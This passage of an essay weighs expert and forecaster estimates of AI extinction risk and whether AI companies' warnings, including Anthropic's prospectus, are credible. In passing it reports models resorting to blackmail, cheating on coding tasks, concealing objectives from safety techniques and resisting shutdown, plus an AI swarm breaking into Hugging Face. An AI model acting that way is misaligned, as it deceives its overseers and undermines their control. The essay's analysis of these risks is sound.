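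They also think we cannot identify the best forecasters by their records. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet under a common scoring rule, showing that she is the worse forecaster would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. This exaggerates the difficulty, because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of them about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true chance below 1 per cent, about a thousand forecasts would be enough, by a rough calculation with the same scoring rule. But even a forecaster with an excellent record on rare wars and earthquakes might have no special insight into superintelligence.

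Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to discuss why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict AI.

In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the blog where the essay appeared, Aryeh L. Englander objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast, and the essay offers no model or track record to support it. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander asks why the policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high. Another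 reader pointed out that the risk from AI depends on what people do about it, whereas forecasts don't change an asteroid's path. If someone estimates the risk at 2 per cent because she expects strict regulation, her estimate is not a reason to go without that regulation.

Forecasters who avoid numbers are still guessing. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but readers can't tell whether he means 2 per cent or 40. Numbers confuse people too. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was *only* 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that word.

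Judgement without a model can have some value. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimated probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent about two weeks before the invasion. However, countries had invaded their neighbours before, and those forecasters soon found out whether they were right.

### What the 5 per cent was a median of

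The 5 per cent figure often cited as the expert view comes from AI Impacts' surveys of researchers who have published at leading AI venues. The 2022 survey asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the median respondent gave the worst outcome 5 per cent. The question gave human extinction only as an example of that outcome, so some respondents may have had other disasters in mind.

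Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked the question again in 2023, and also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

| What the 2023 survey asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcomes (e.g. extinction), if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
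| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The numbers in the last row are too high to be consistent with the others. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each question, but chance would rarely produce a gap this large between groups of this size. Perhaps mentioning a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

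The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* wrongly reported the median, 5 per cent, as the mean. A researcher who gives 5 per cent isn't necessarily a pessimist, since 68.3 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

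Wording made a bigger difference elsewhere in the survey. When Grace and her team asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, but when they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Those who had first seen examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, gave the far lower estimates. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she knows of only one such result, and that someone who means one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5.

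Critics also suspect that worried researchers were keener to take part. AI Impacts counted 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15 per cent. Grace reasonably replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95 per cent of the people who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so committed campaigners probably did not inflate the result. But this defence weakens the figure as expert opinion, because people who had hardly considered the question gave much the same answer as everyone else.

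Grace thinks the forecasts are worth having, though she doesn't claim they are reliable. Her reasons are that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried, and that every policy relies on some guess about the future, even if nobody writes it down.

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, although researchers had answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The median had doubled from 5 per cent, but the mean had risen by only about two points. If most people answer in round numbers, a modest change of opinion can move the median that far. The response rate had fallen to 10 per cent, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Hanania,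 in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything.

Researchers may have become more willing to slow down since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which asked a different question, about 35 per cent preferred slower progress.

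### The answer depends on who answers

The median varies more than a hundredfold between groups.

| Who answered | Median |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% |
| 241 language models | 10% |
| Audience before a public event at Harvard | about 50% |

The tournament asked about extinction by 2100, and the others asked about extinction or severe disempowerment without a date, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Its respondents had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and their question added the word "unimpeded", which may have raised their answers.

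In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90 per cent of the models' answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Such close agreement may be less impressive than it would be among human experts, because language models learn from much of the same text, including articles about these surveys, and may be repeating a popular figure.

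Some recent panels have asked about nearer and less total disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. For 18 of them, the experts thought a catastrophe by 2030 was more than 10 per cent likely if the world carries on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a single severe hurricane can cause a loss that large, so these figures are not estimates of p(doom). If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from every one of them would be at most 0.9¹⁸, or 15 per cent. The chance could be higher because the risks overlap, since one cyberattack could count under several headings.

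The advantage of such forecasts is that they can publicly turn out to be wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts see a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid, and anyone can check the outcome that year. Expert panels can still cause confusion. The summary in *Introducing LEAP* says that the average expert sees a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but a reader who checked the full report disputes that the experts said this.

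For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who work on AI and received 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it will have no goals of its own, that we can always switch it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Although 43 per cent of the sample called catastrophic risks overstated, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, because a person can think a risk is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it.

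The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always switch AI off, against 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from ignorance of the research. The scepticism could equally cause the ignorance, since a researcher who finds the fears silly has little reason to learn the vocabulary. The sample also included safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme where Field did the work, and including them would by itself produce some of the pattern. Field also asked participants to read a short text, in most cases a warning about technology, but their opinions hardly changed.

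### What would count against the thesis

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the best-known case for doom isn't open to evidence at all. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and begin by remarking that critics say their work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the matter. (Mechanize also sponsored Hanania's post.)

Barnett and colleagues criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They read it as claiming that AI trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences alien to ours and, once it is more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They want a prediction about weaker systems that could turn out to be false, and they say the book offers parables instead. They don't demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof.

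Barnett and colleagues think everyday experience with AI already counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis. Millions of people use these systems in situations that never came up in training, and hardly anyone catches them plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning could explain away anyone's good behaviour. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we eat the cookies unless we have a specific reason to suspect it.

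Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence in an online appendix, including cases of models that resorted to blackmail, cheated on coding tasks or produced antisemitic abuse. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human failings, so they fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives.

Barnett and colleagues are right that the book's defenders give very little weight to friendly behaviour, but "unfalsifiable" is too strong. If well-behaved chatbots are evidence against the thesis, it is testable. Their own alternative is at least as flexible, because humans have done almost everything, from acts of kindness to genocide, and it is hard to think of any misbehaviour that would refute it. When models act in alien ways in response to prompts designed to confuse them, Barnett and colleagues dismiss this as a poor guide to future systems. The opposite claim, that AI will never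 kill everyone, is even harder to test, because only extinction could refute it.

A fairer test would check Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers can't predict what preferences training will produce. Their book's case would be weaker if researchers repeatedly predicted a model's motives from its training, confirmed the predictions by examining its inner workings as well as its behaviour, and kept succeeding as models became more capable. Repeated failure would strengthen their case.

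Even then, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the final step is different because engineers get only one try. They think an AI able to kill everyone won't let anybody correct it. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't wipe out humanity. They expect AI to pass through similar stages, in which people can find faults and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This is the best part of their essay because people can check the claims it relies on, which are that AI will gain power gradually and that its faults will show before they become deadly.

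Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised several objections to the essay. One argued that the case for AI risk has to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who wants to see the catastrophe first, but some of the argument's premises are empirical claims about how training shapes an AI. Another reader called alien preferences a red herring, because human preferences differ too and a selfish person who became superintelligent could also be a disaster. On this view, an AI with human vices could still be dangerous. This seems right, and it holds even if Barnett and colleagues are correct about human drives.

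Another complaint was that the essay did not try to strengthen the argument before refuting it. The reason already given was that the AI safety community has no standard argument, and that this book comes closest to one. But the book argues that doom is nearly certain. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent already thinks it much more likely that AI will turn out to be controllable, or less powerful than feared, and can accept most of the essay without changing that estimate.

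### Big bang, low bar

Governments have to decide how to treat the warnings even if nobody can measure the risk. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) proposes that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks the editors of *Nature* overlooked this when they dismissed fears of extinction.

The rule follows from multiplying the chance of extinction by the number of people who would die, about 8 billion.

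| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 0.38% (the median superforecaster) | about 30 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 |

If there is a 1 per cent chance that everybody dies, and otherwise nobody does, the average number of deaths, weighted by probability, is 80 million. This is why a chance that would be trivial for a lost suitcase isn't trivial here. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

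Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals in its booster rockets might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was closer to one in 100. Price concludes that people who dismiss a warning about something far worse should have to show that they are almost certainly right.

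Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the other side, and ordinary practice supports both approaches. Paying for research into AI risk is more like treating a possible heart attack, which emergency rooms do on suspicion because missing one could be fatal. Forbidding a company to release a model is more like convicting a defendant, which courts do only if the prosecution proves its case, because punishing an innocent person is a serious wrong.

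### Tiny chances and unknown ones

The usual objection to reasoning like Price's is Pascal's mugging. A stranger says that he has magic powers and will kill a vast number of people unless you give him your wallet. You think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth. If he threatens 8 billion people, the expected loss is 0.008 deaths, and you can refuse. If he threatens 10²⁰ people, the expected loss is 100 million deaths, and by the same reasoning you should give him the wallet. Since he can always name a bigger number, anyone who decides by expected loss will hand over a wallet to every such stranger.

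AI is not a case of this kind if we count only people alive now, because the loss can't exceed 8 billion lives, so a small enough chance of it is negligible. The mugging argument applies again if we also count everyone who might ever be born. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this idea strongly influences the AI safety community and is why some people are convinced that AI should be society's top priority.

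Price instead answers that Pascal's mugging isn't relevant because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". But Narayanan and Kapoor regard those probabilities as guesses. If they are right, Price can't use the figures to show that the risk is large enough to escape the objection. He replies that risk managers always work with rough and contested probabilities, and that nobody had run large statistical trials before the Challenger launch either. The comparison is limited because the shuttle engineers had worked on the parts they warned about, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. Price admits that the link between the experts and the danger is less direct for AI.

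A government, however, only needs to know whether the probability is high enough to make a particular measure worthwhile, not its exact value. A risk researcher similarly says in a comment on Marcus's site that p(doom) matters only in relation to specific decisions.

Suppose that delaying advanced AI would cost a million lives, because new medicines would arrive later, but would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If *p* is the chance of extinction without the delay, the delay saves more lives than it costs when

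0.1 × *p* × 8 billion > 1 million

which means when *p* is above 0.125 per cent. The median superforecaster's estimate is above that line, and one in a million is far below it. If we can't say which side the true risk is on, Price's rule can't tell us whether to delay. Now take a much cheaper measure, one that costs the equivalent of ten lives and removes only a thousandth of the risk. It is worthwhile if *p* is above about one in 800,000, and someone would need a lot of confidence to insist that the risk is lower than that.

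So the critics' point that the probabilities are unknown is a serious objection to halting AI but a weak objection to inspecting it. Price asks only that people take the risk seriously and leaves open what they should do about it. His rule also applies to remedies. If Narayanan and Kapoor are even possibly right that restrictions would make extinction more likely, a government that wants to restrict AI has to take that possibility just as seriously.

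## Warnings from people who build and sell AI

Governments and voters who can't measure the risk of extinction have to rely on people who know AI well, many of whom own part of a company that sells it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. When the company's shares began trading in November 2026, he and his six co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

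Some critics say that such warnings are advertising. Others say that executives use them to get rules that keep competitors out. Still others find it inconsistent to warn that AI is dangerous while racing to build it. Each criticism can apply to a speaker without the others.

### Doom as advertising

A product that could end the world must be very powerful, so a warning about it can also serve as a sales pitch. Techdirt made this charge against OpenAI's Sam Altman in April 2023, citing Brian Merchant of the LA Times, who wrote that scaring off customers is not a concern "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises". The article compares OpenAI with Facebook, whose critics blamed it for swinging elections and, in doing so, also told its advertisers that it could persuade anyone of anything.

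The comparison is only partly right. Facebook's advertisers were paying for persuasion, whereas no company wants to buy a chatbot that might slip out of its control. An extinction warning can give customers and investors only a vague sense that the technology is enormous. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), an article on a marketing trade site, calls the resulting gain an "apocalypse premium" and credits it with near-trillion-dollar valuations, but does not try to measure it.

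Any premium that such warnings add to a company's share price would be hard to measure. Anthropic's shares jumped on their first day, weeks after the company had told investors that its technology might endanger humanity, and the warning could have contributed. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 at $35 billion, which is an ordinary reason to want its shares. An analyst quoted by The Korea Times thought that some buyers did not want to miss out.

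### Rules that shut out rivals

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers made more money when the shops were shut. Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, while the bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that protect them from startups and open source projects. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of fearmongering to achieve regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to a company's own advantage. Both men come from venture capital, an industry with its own reasons to dislike such rules.

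In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a milder version of the charge. He believes Amodei means what he says, but thinks Amodei only asks for regulation that gives Anthropic an edge, such as the testing and auditing it already does.

A company that wanted rules only to hurt its competitors would support the ones it already meets and resist any that restrict it. Anthropic's record is mixed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus describes getting AI to improve AI as the core of its business plan and says the company will lose to its rivals without it. A speed limit would therefore restrict Anthropic, but it would also restrict the companies behind it, which favors whoever is ahead when the limit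 takes effect. Karpf thinks Anthropic is currently ahead.

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival companies, supported Amodei's broader call to slow down. They had little reason to do so if he was trying to shut them out, although the big companies could still gain together at the expense of newcomers. Even if every executive wanted a slowdown for profit, as bootleggers wanted Prohibition, that would not show whether AI is dangerous, any more than the bootleggers' profits showed whether drinking was harmful.

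### Building what you fear

A July 2023 essay in the Boston Globe argued that people who warn of a danger while racing to build it damage trust in science. No direct evidence of such damage has turned up. The State of AI cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. But people can expect harm from AI and still trust scientists.

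People who warn about AI while building it may be inconsistent, but that doesn't mean they are lying. A doctor who smokes can be sincere and correct about cigarettes. Building a dangerous machine can even be consistent with fearing it. Suppose reckless companies will build superintelligence anyway, with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a careful company could reduce this to 15 per cent by joining them and taking the lead. Its founders can believe their product has a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone and still think it right to build it. But if their joining also makes the others hurry, and this adds six percentage points, the risk becomes 21 per cent, which is higher than if they had stayed out.

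Amodei calls his version of this strategy the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also promises that the company would stop if it no longer believed anyone could build AI safely.

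This defence is weak because any company can use it. In his resignation thread, which Dalmacija Danas published in Croatian in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, Jacob Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to do it themselves. If a rival's staff believe the same about themselves, people at both companies will race with a clear conscience. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) calls the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap".

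Karpf is less forgiving and points out that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step toward reducing AI's risks. A company in such a race does need money, but this argument for a record share sale could justify almost any commercial decision.

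### The own goal

People with nothing to sell may have helped the companies too. Marcus argued in March 2026 that sincere doomers had sped AI up when they wanted to slow it down. In his account, their claims that human-level AI was close and would change the world gave free publicity to the companies that make language models, because the doomers were nominally independent and had influence in Washington. He says the claims also helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on those models.

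Marcus's main example is Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then got a contract from Altman that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus suspects that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because he had heard for years how powerful the technology was.

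Altman has provided better evidence than Marcus that warnings about AI backfired. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. The tweet was partly a taunt, but it describes a time when the companies had no product to show investors and an exciting idea could matter a great deal.

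The argument is weaker for recent years because investors and officials can now use the products themselves and read the companies' accounts. Marcus's claim that governments have taken the technology "by force" also fits badly with Nolan's report that President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models.

Marcus mainly blames the doomers for exaggerating, but an accurate warning could do the same damage. If human-level AI were two years away, investors who learnt this would still want to buy shares. So anyone who believes AI will soon be very powerful has to weigh the publicity a warning gives the companies against the time it gives everyone else to prepare. Marcus also wants society to prepare, and says even ten or twenty years isn't a lot of time.

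### When an interested warning is evidence

A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that the speaker would have kept quiet if there were no danger. Anna, the listener in the earlier example about false alarms, thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 19. When a speaker warns her, she divides the chance that he would do so if the model were dangerous by the chance that he would do so if it were safe, then multiplies her odds by the result. The figures in the table are invented.

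| Who warns her | Chance of a warning if dangerous | Chance of a warning if safe | Odds multiplied by | Her 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impartial researcher | 90% | 10% | 9 | 32% |
| A company that profits from alarm | 90% | 80% | about 1.1 | 5.6% |
| A company that alarm would hurt | 30% | 2% | 15 | 44% |

A warning from a company that profits from alarm is almost no evidence of danger, because the company would probably have said the same about a harmless model. A company that alarm would hurt usually keeps quiet, even about a dangerous model, so when it does give a warning, that warning deserves more weight than a neutral researcher's. How seriously to take AI companies' warnings therefore depends heavily on whether doom really works as advertising.

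A speaker who makes a sacrifice shows that he believes in the danger, but he could still be wrong. Suppose a safety researcher always says what he thinks. If the danger is real, there is a 90 per cent chance that he believes in it. If it isn't, the chance is still 60 per cent, because people who are already frightened tend to choose his job. His warning therefore multiplies Anna's odds that the danger is real by only 1.5.

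She also can't multiply again for every colleague who agrees with him, because people who share an office and read the same papers can easily make the same mistake.

### Hinton, Coxon and Hubinger

Geoffrey Hinton was 75 and had already won the Turing Award when he left Google to speak out about AI, so he had less to lose than a younger researcher, and the warnings have made him much more famous. But he was also casting doubt on the work that his reputation rests on, and he no longer had an employer to promote. This makes his sincerity hard to question, though he could be sincere and still be wrong. Prospect notes that he also suspects that today's AI is conscious or aware, a view that very few cognitive scientists share.

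Coxon gave up more relative to what he had. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees own none of their shares until they have stayed for six. If he had waited two more months, he would have owned shares in a company about to go public. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. According to Stanciuc, he was leaving the industry altogether, so he wasn't promoting a new employer either.

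He still owns shares in OpenAI, though. If warnings of doom are good advertising, his may have made those shares more valuable. If they put investors off, he lowered the shares' value as well as giving up his job. He also gained attention, as his post had more than 115 million views by the next day. But a researcher who cared only about attention or money had easier ways to get them than resigning when he did, so his warning is good evidence that he is afraid.

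The headline of the *Scoop* article calls Coxon a whistleblower. He told Mills, however, that he worried Anthropic would compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors but had not seen it do so. A whistleblower normally reveals something that he saw and others can check, whereas Coxon mostly offered a forecast, which is weaker evidence of danger. In the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he asks researchers at the companies, including his former colleagues, whether they would want to start training a superintelligence without thoroughly understanding its mind, and suggests that they use the moment to demand different conditions.

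Evan Hubinger backed him the next day. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which involves making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His figure of more than 10 per cent got the headlines, but his comments on Anthropic's own work are better evidence. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. An extinction warning may make the product sound impressive, but it is hard to see how admitting that the company can't yet make it safe would help to sell it. Hubinger also risked annoying his managers shortly before a share sale, and he presumably had a financial interest in that sale going well. However, he had one reason to speak even if the danger was small, since an unsolved problem justifies the budget of the team working on it.

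Prospect was dismayed that journalists showed so little interest in where these claims came from. It thinks most of them assumed that the people who make the technology know best. In the same article, Emily Bender complains about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. She thinks people from the industry are believed whether they praise AI or fear it, while their critics are ignored or put in a "sceptics box".

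This criticism is mostly fair because, as Marcus said of Coxon, working inside an AI company doesn't make someone an expert on the world outside it. But not all the coverage was credulous. Mills was asking Coxon about his finances within a day. Builders also know relevant things that outsiders don't. Hubinger, for example, is far better placed than a linguist to know whether Anthropic has a plan.

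### Amodei's call to slow down

Four days after Hubinger's post, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that he feared a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, and he compared trying to solve their safety problems then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

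He proposed three steps:

- Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

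Anthropic committed only to letting the evaluators in. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* says he "announced a precautionary slowdown", but he had mostly called for one.

Amodei had a lot to lose if Anthropic slowed down alone. WOKV reports that each co-founder planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering and keep more than $17 billion. He had much less to lose by asking everyone to slow down together, and something to gain. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so a reputation for caution helps the company. He might well have written a similar essay about a smaller danger, so Anna should probably multiply her odds by a number closer to 1.1 than to 9. She should give more weight to his admission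 that Anthropic had also had incidents like the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, because it embarrasses the company and outsiders can investigate it.

Karpf doubts that even the evaluators would be much of a burden on Anthropic. He imagines them working inside the company for perhaps a fifth of what the people beside them earn, and expects that they would soon apply for jobs there. Banks accept embedded supervisors only because the law requires it, and without such a law he expects something closer to Enron's relationship with its accountants, Arthur Andersen. This is a strong objection to relying on companies to volunteer. But Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already called on governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, and Part 2, published in November, outlines a law that would also cover risk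 assessments, testing and audits.

The better test of Amodei's sincerity is whether Anthropic delays a release for safety when doing so costs it money and its competitors carry on. On the day of the listing, he promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That sounds like a promise to slow down alone if necessary, but thezvi had read the prospectus, published less than a month before, as saying that apart from the evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only with the rest of the industry.

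The quarrel with the Pentagon does show that Anthropic will sometimes risk harm to its business for a principle. Nolan reports that the company warned investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation and drive customers away, however the court case ended. But the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice to prevent extinction.

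### Whether the companies toned it down for investors

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a share sale. About two weeks later, The State of AI reported that investors had begun asking AI founders, off the record, to stop frightening their customers. The claim came second-hand from the computer scientist Cal Newport, and the article names none of the investors or founders. The article also predicted that the word "existential" would give way to "enterprise-grade".

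In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and asked how Anthropic's lawyers would handle it. In the prospectus, which became public on 26 October, Anthropic says that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this worry. It adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also mentions warnings that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail.

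Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic spent 93 of 335 pages on risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) charts word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. A longer discussion of risks isn't necessarily more candid, though. The same chart lists 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that nobody accuses of endangering humanity.

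Companies have good reason to list every danger they know of in a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over one that was left out. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have included extinction even if they thought it very unlikely, so its inclusion is weak evidence of the size of the risk. The State of AI argued in September that discussing the subject had unusually few consequences for Anthropic until its officers and directors had to sign a document about it. But shareholders have little reason to sue over a danger that never materializes, so the signatures are a weaker test than they seem.

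The people who worry most about AI thought the prospectus was too mild. One of them, thezvi, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it makes the problem of controlling AI sound fairly ordinary.

It's difficult to blame the share sale for this, because Amodei was already careful about his tone months before the draft filing. In a January 2026 essay, he urged people to "avoid doomerism" and criticised the "quasi-religious" language of some earlier warnings. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi called this a false story that blamed the most worried people for the backlash against them. Quartz thought the essay also read as "a positioning statement". In September, with the sale approaching, Amodei became more insistent and called for a slowdown.

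So Anthropic did not drop the subject before selling its shares. It may well have chosen milder words for investors than Hubinger used on social media, but it would take a systematic comparison of its statements over several years to show that the sale was the reason. OpenAI has not yet gone public, and its prospectus will be a useful second case.

Critics who dismiss both the loud and the quieter warnings as marketing should also explain to the companies what would show sincerity, and delaying a profitable product would be a good example.

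### People with no shares to sell

Many people who warn about AI would gain nothing from a higher Anthropic share price. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are academics. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop companies from building superintelligence, so marketing would be a strange motive for their warnings.

Techdirt answers that for campaigners like Yudkowsky, panic is the product and the source of their income. Anna should allow for that financial interest, although a campaigner's income doesn't depend on the success of any AI company. Techdirt has a better point about who pays for the campaigning. The Future of Life Institute started with a $10 million donation from Musk, and the Musk Foundation provided €3.5 million of the institute's €4 million in funding in 2021. Musk founded xAI within months of the institute's pause letter. These ties blur the line between campaigners and builders,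 though they don't show that Musk influenced the letter's text.

Sceptics have interests too. An investor in AI startups would probably call AI safe whether or not it was, so Andreessen's reassurance should persuade Anna about as little as a warning from a company that profits from alarm. If she discounts only the warnings, she will end up believing the side she suspected less to begin with.

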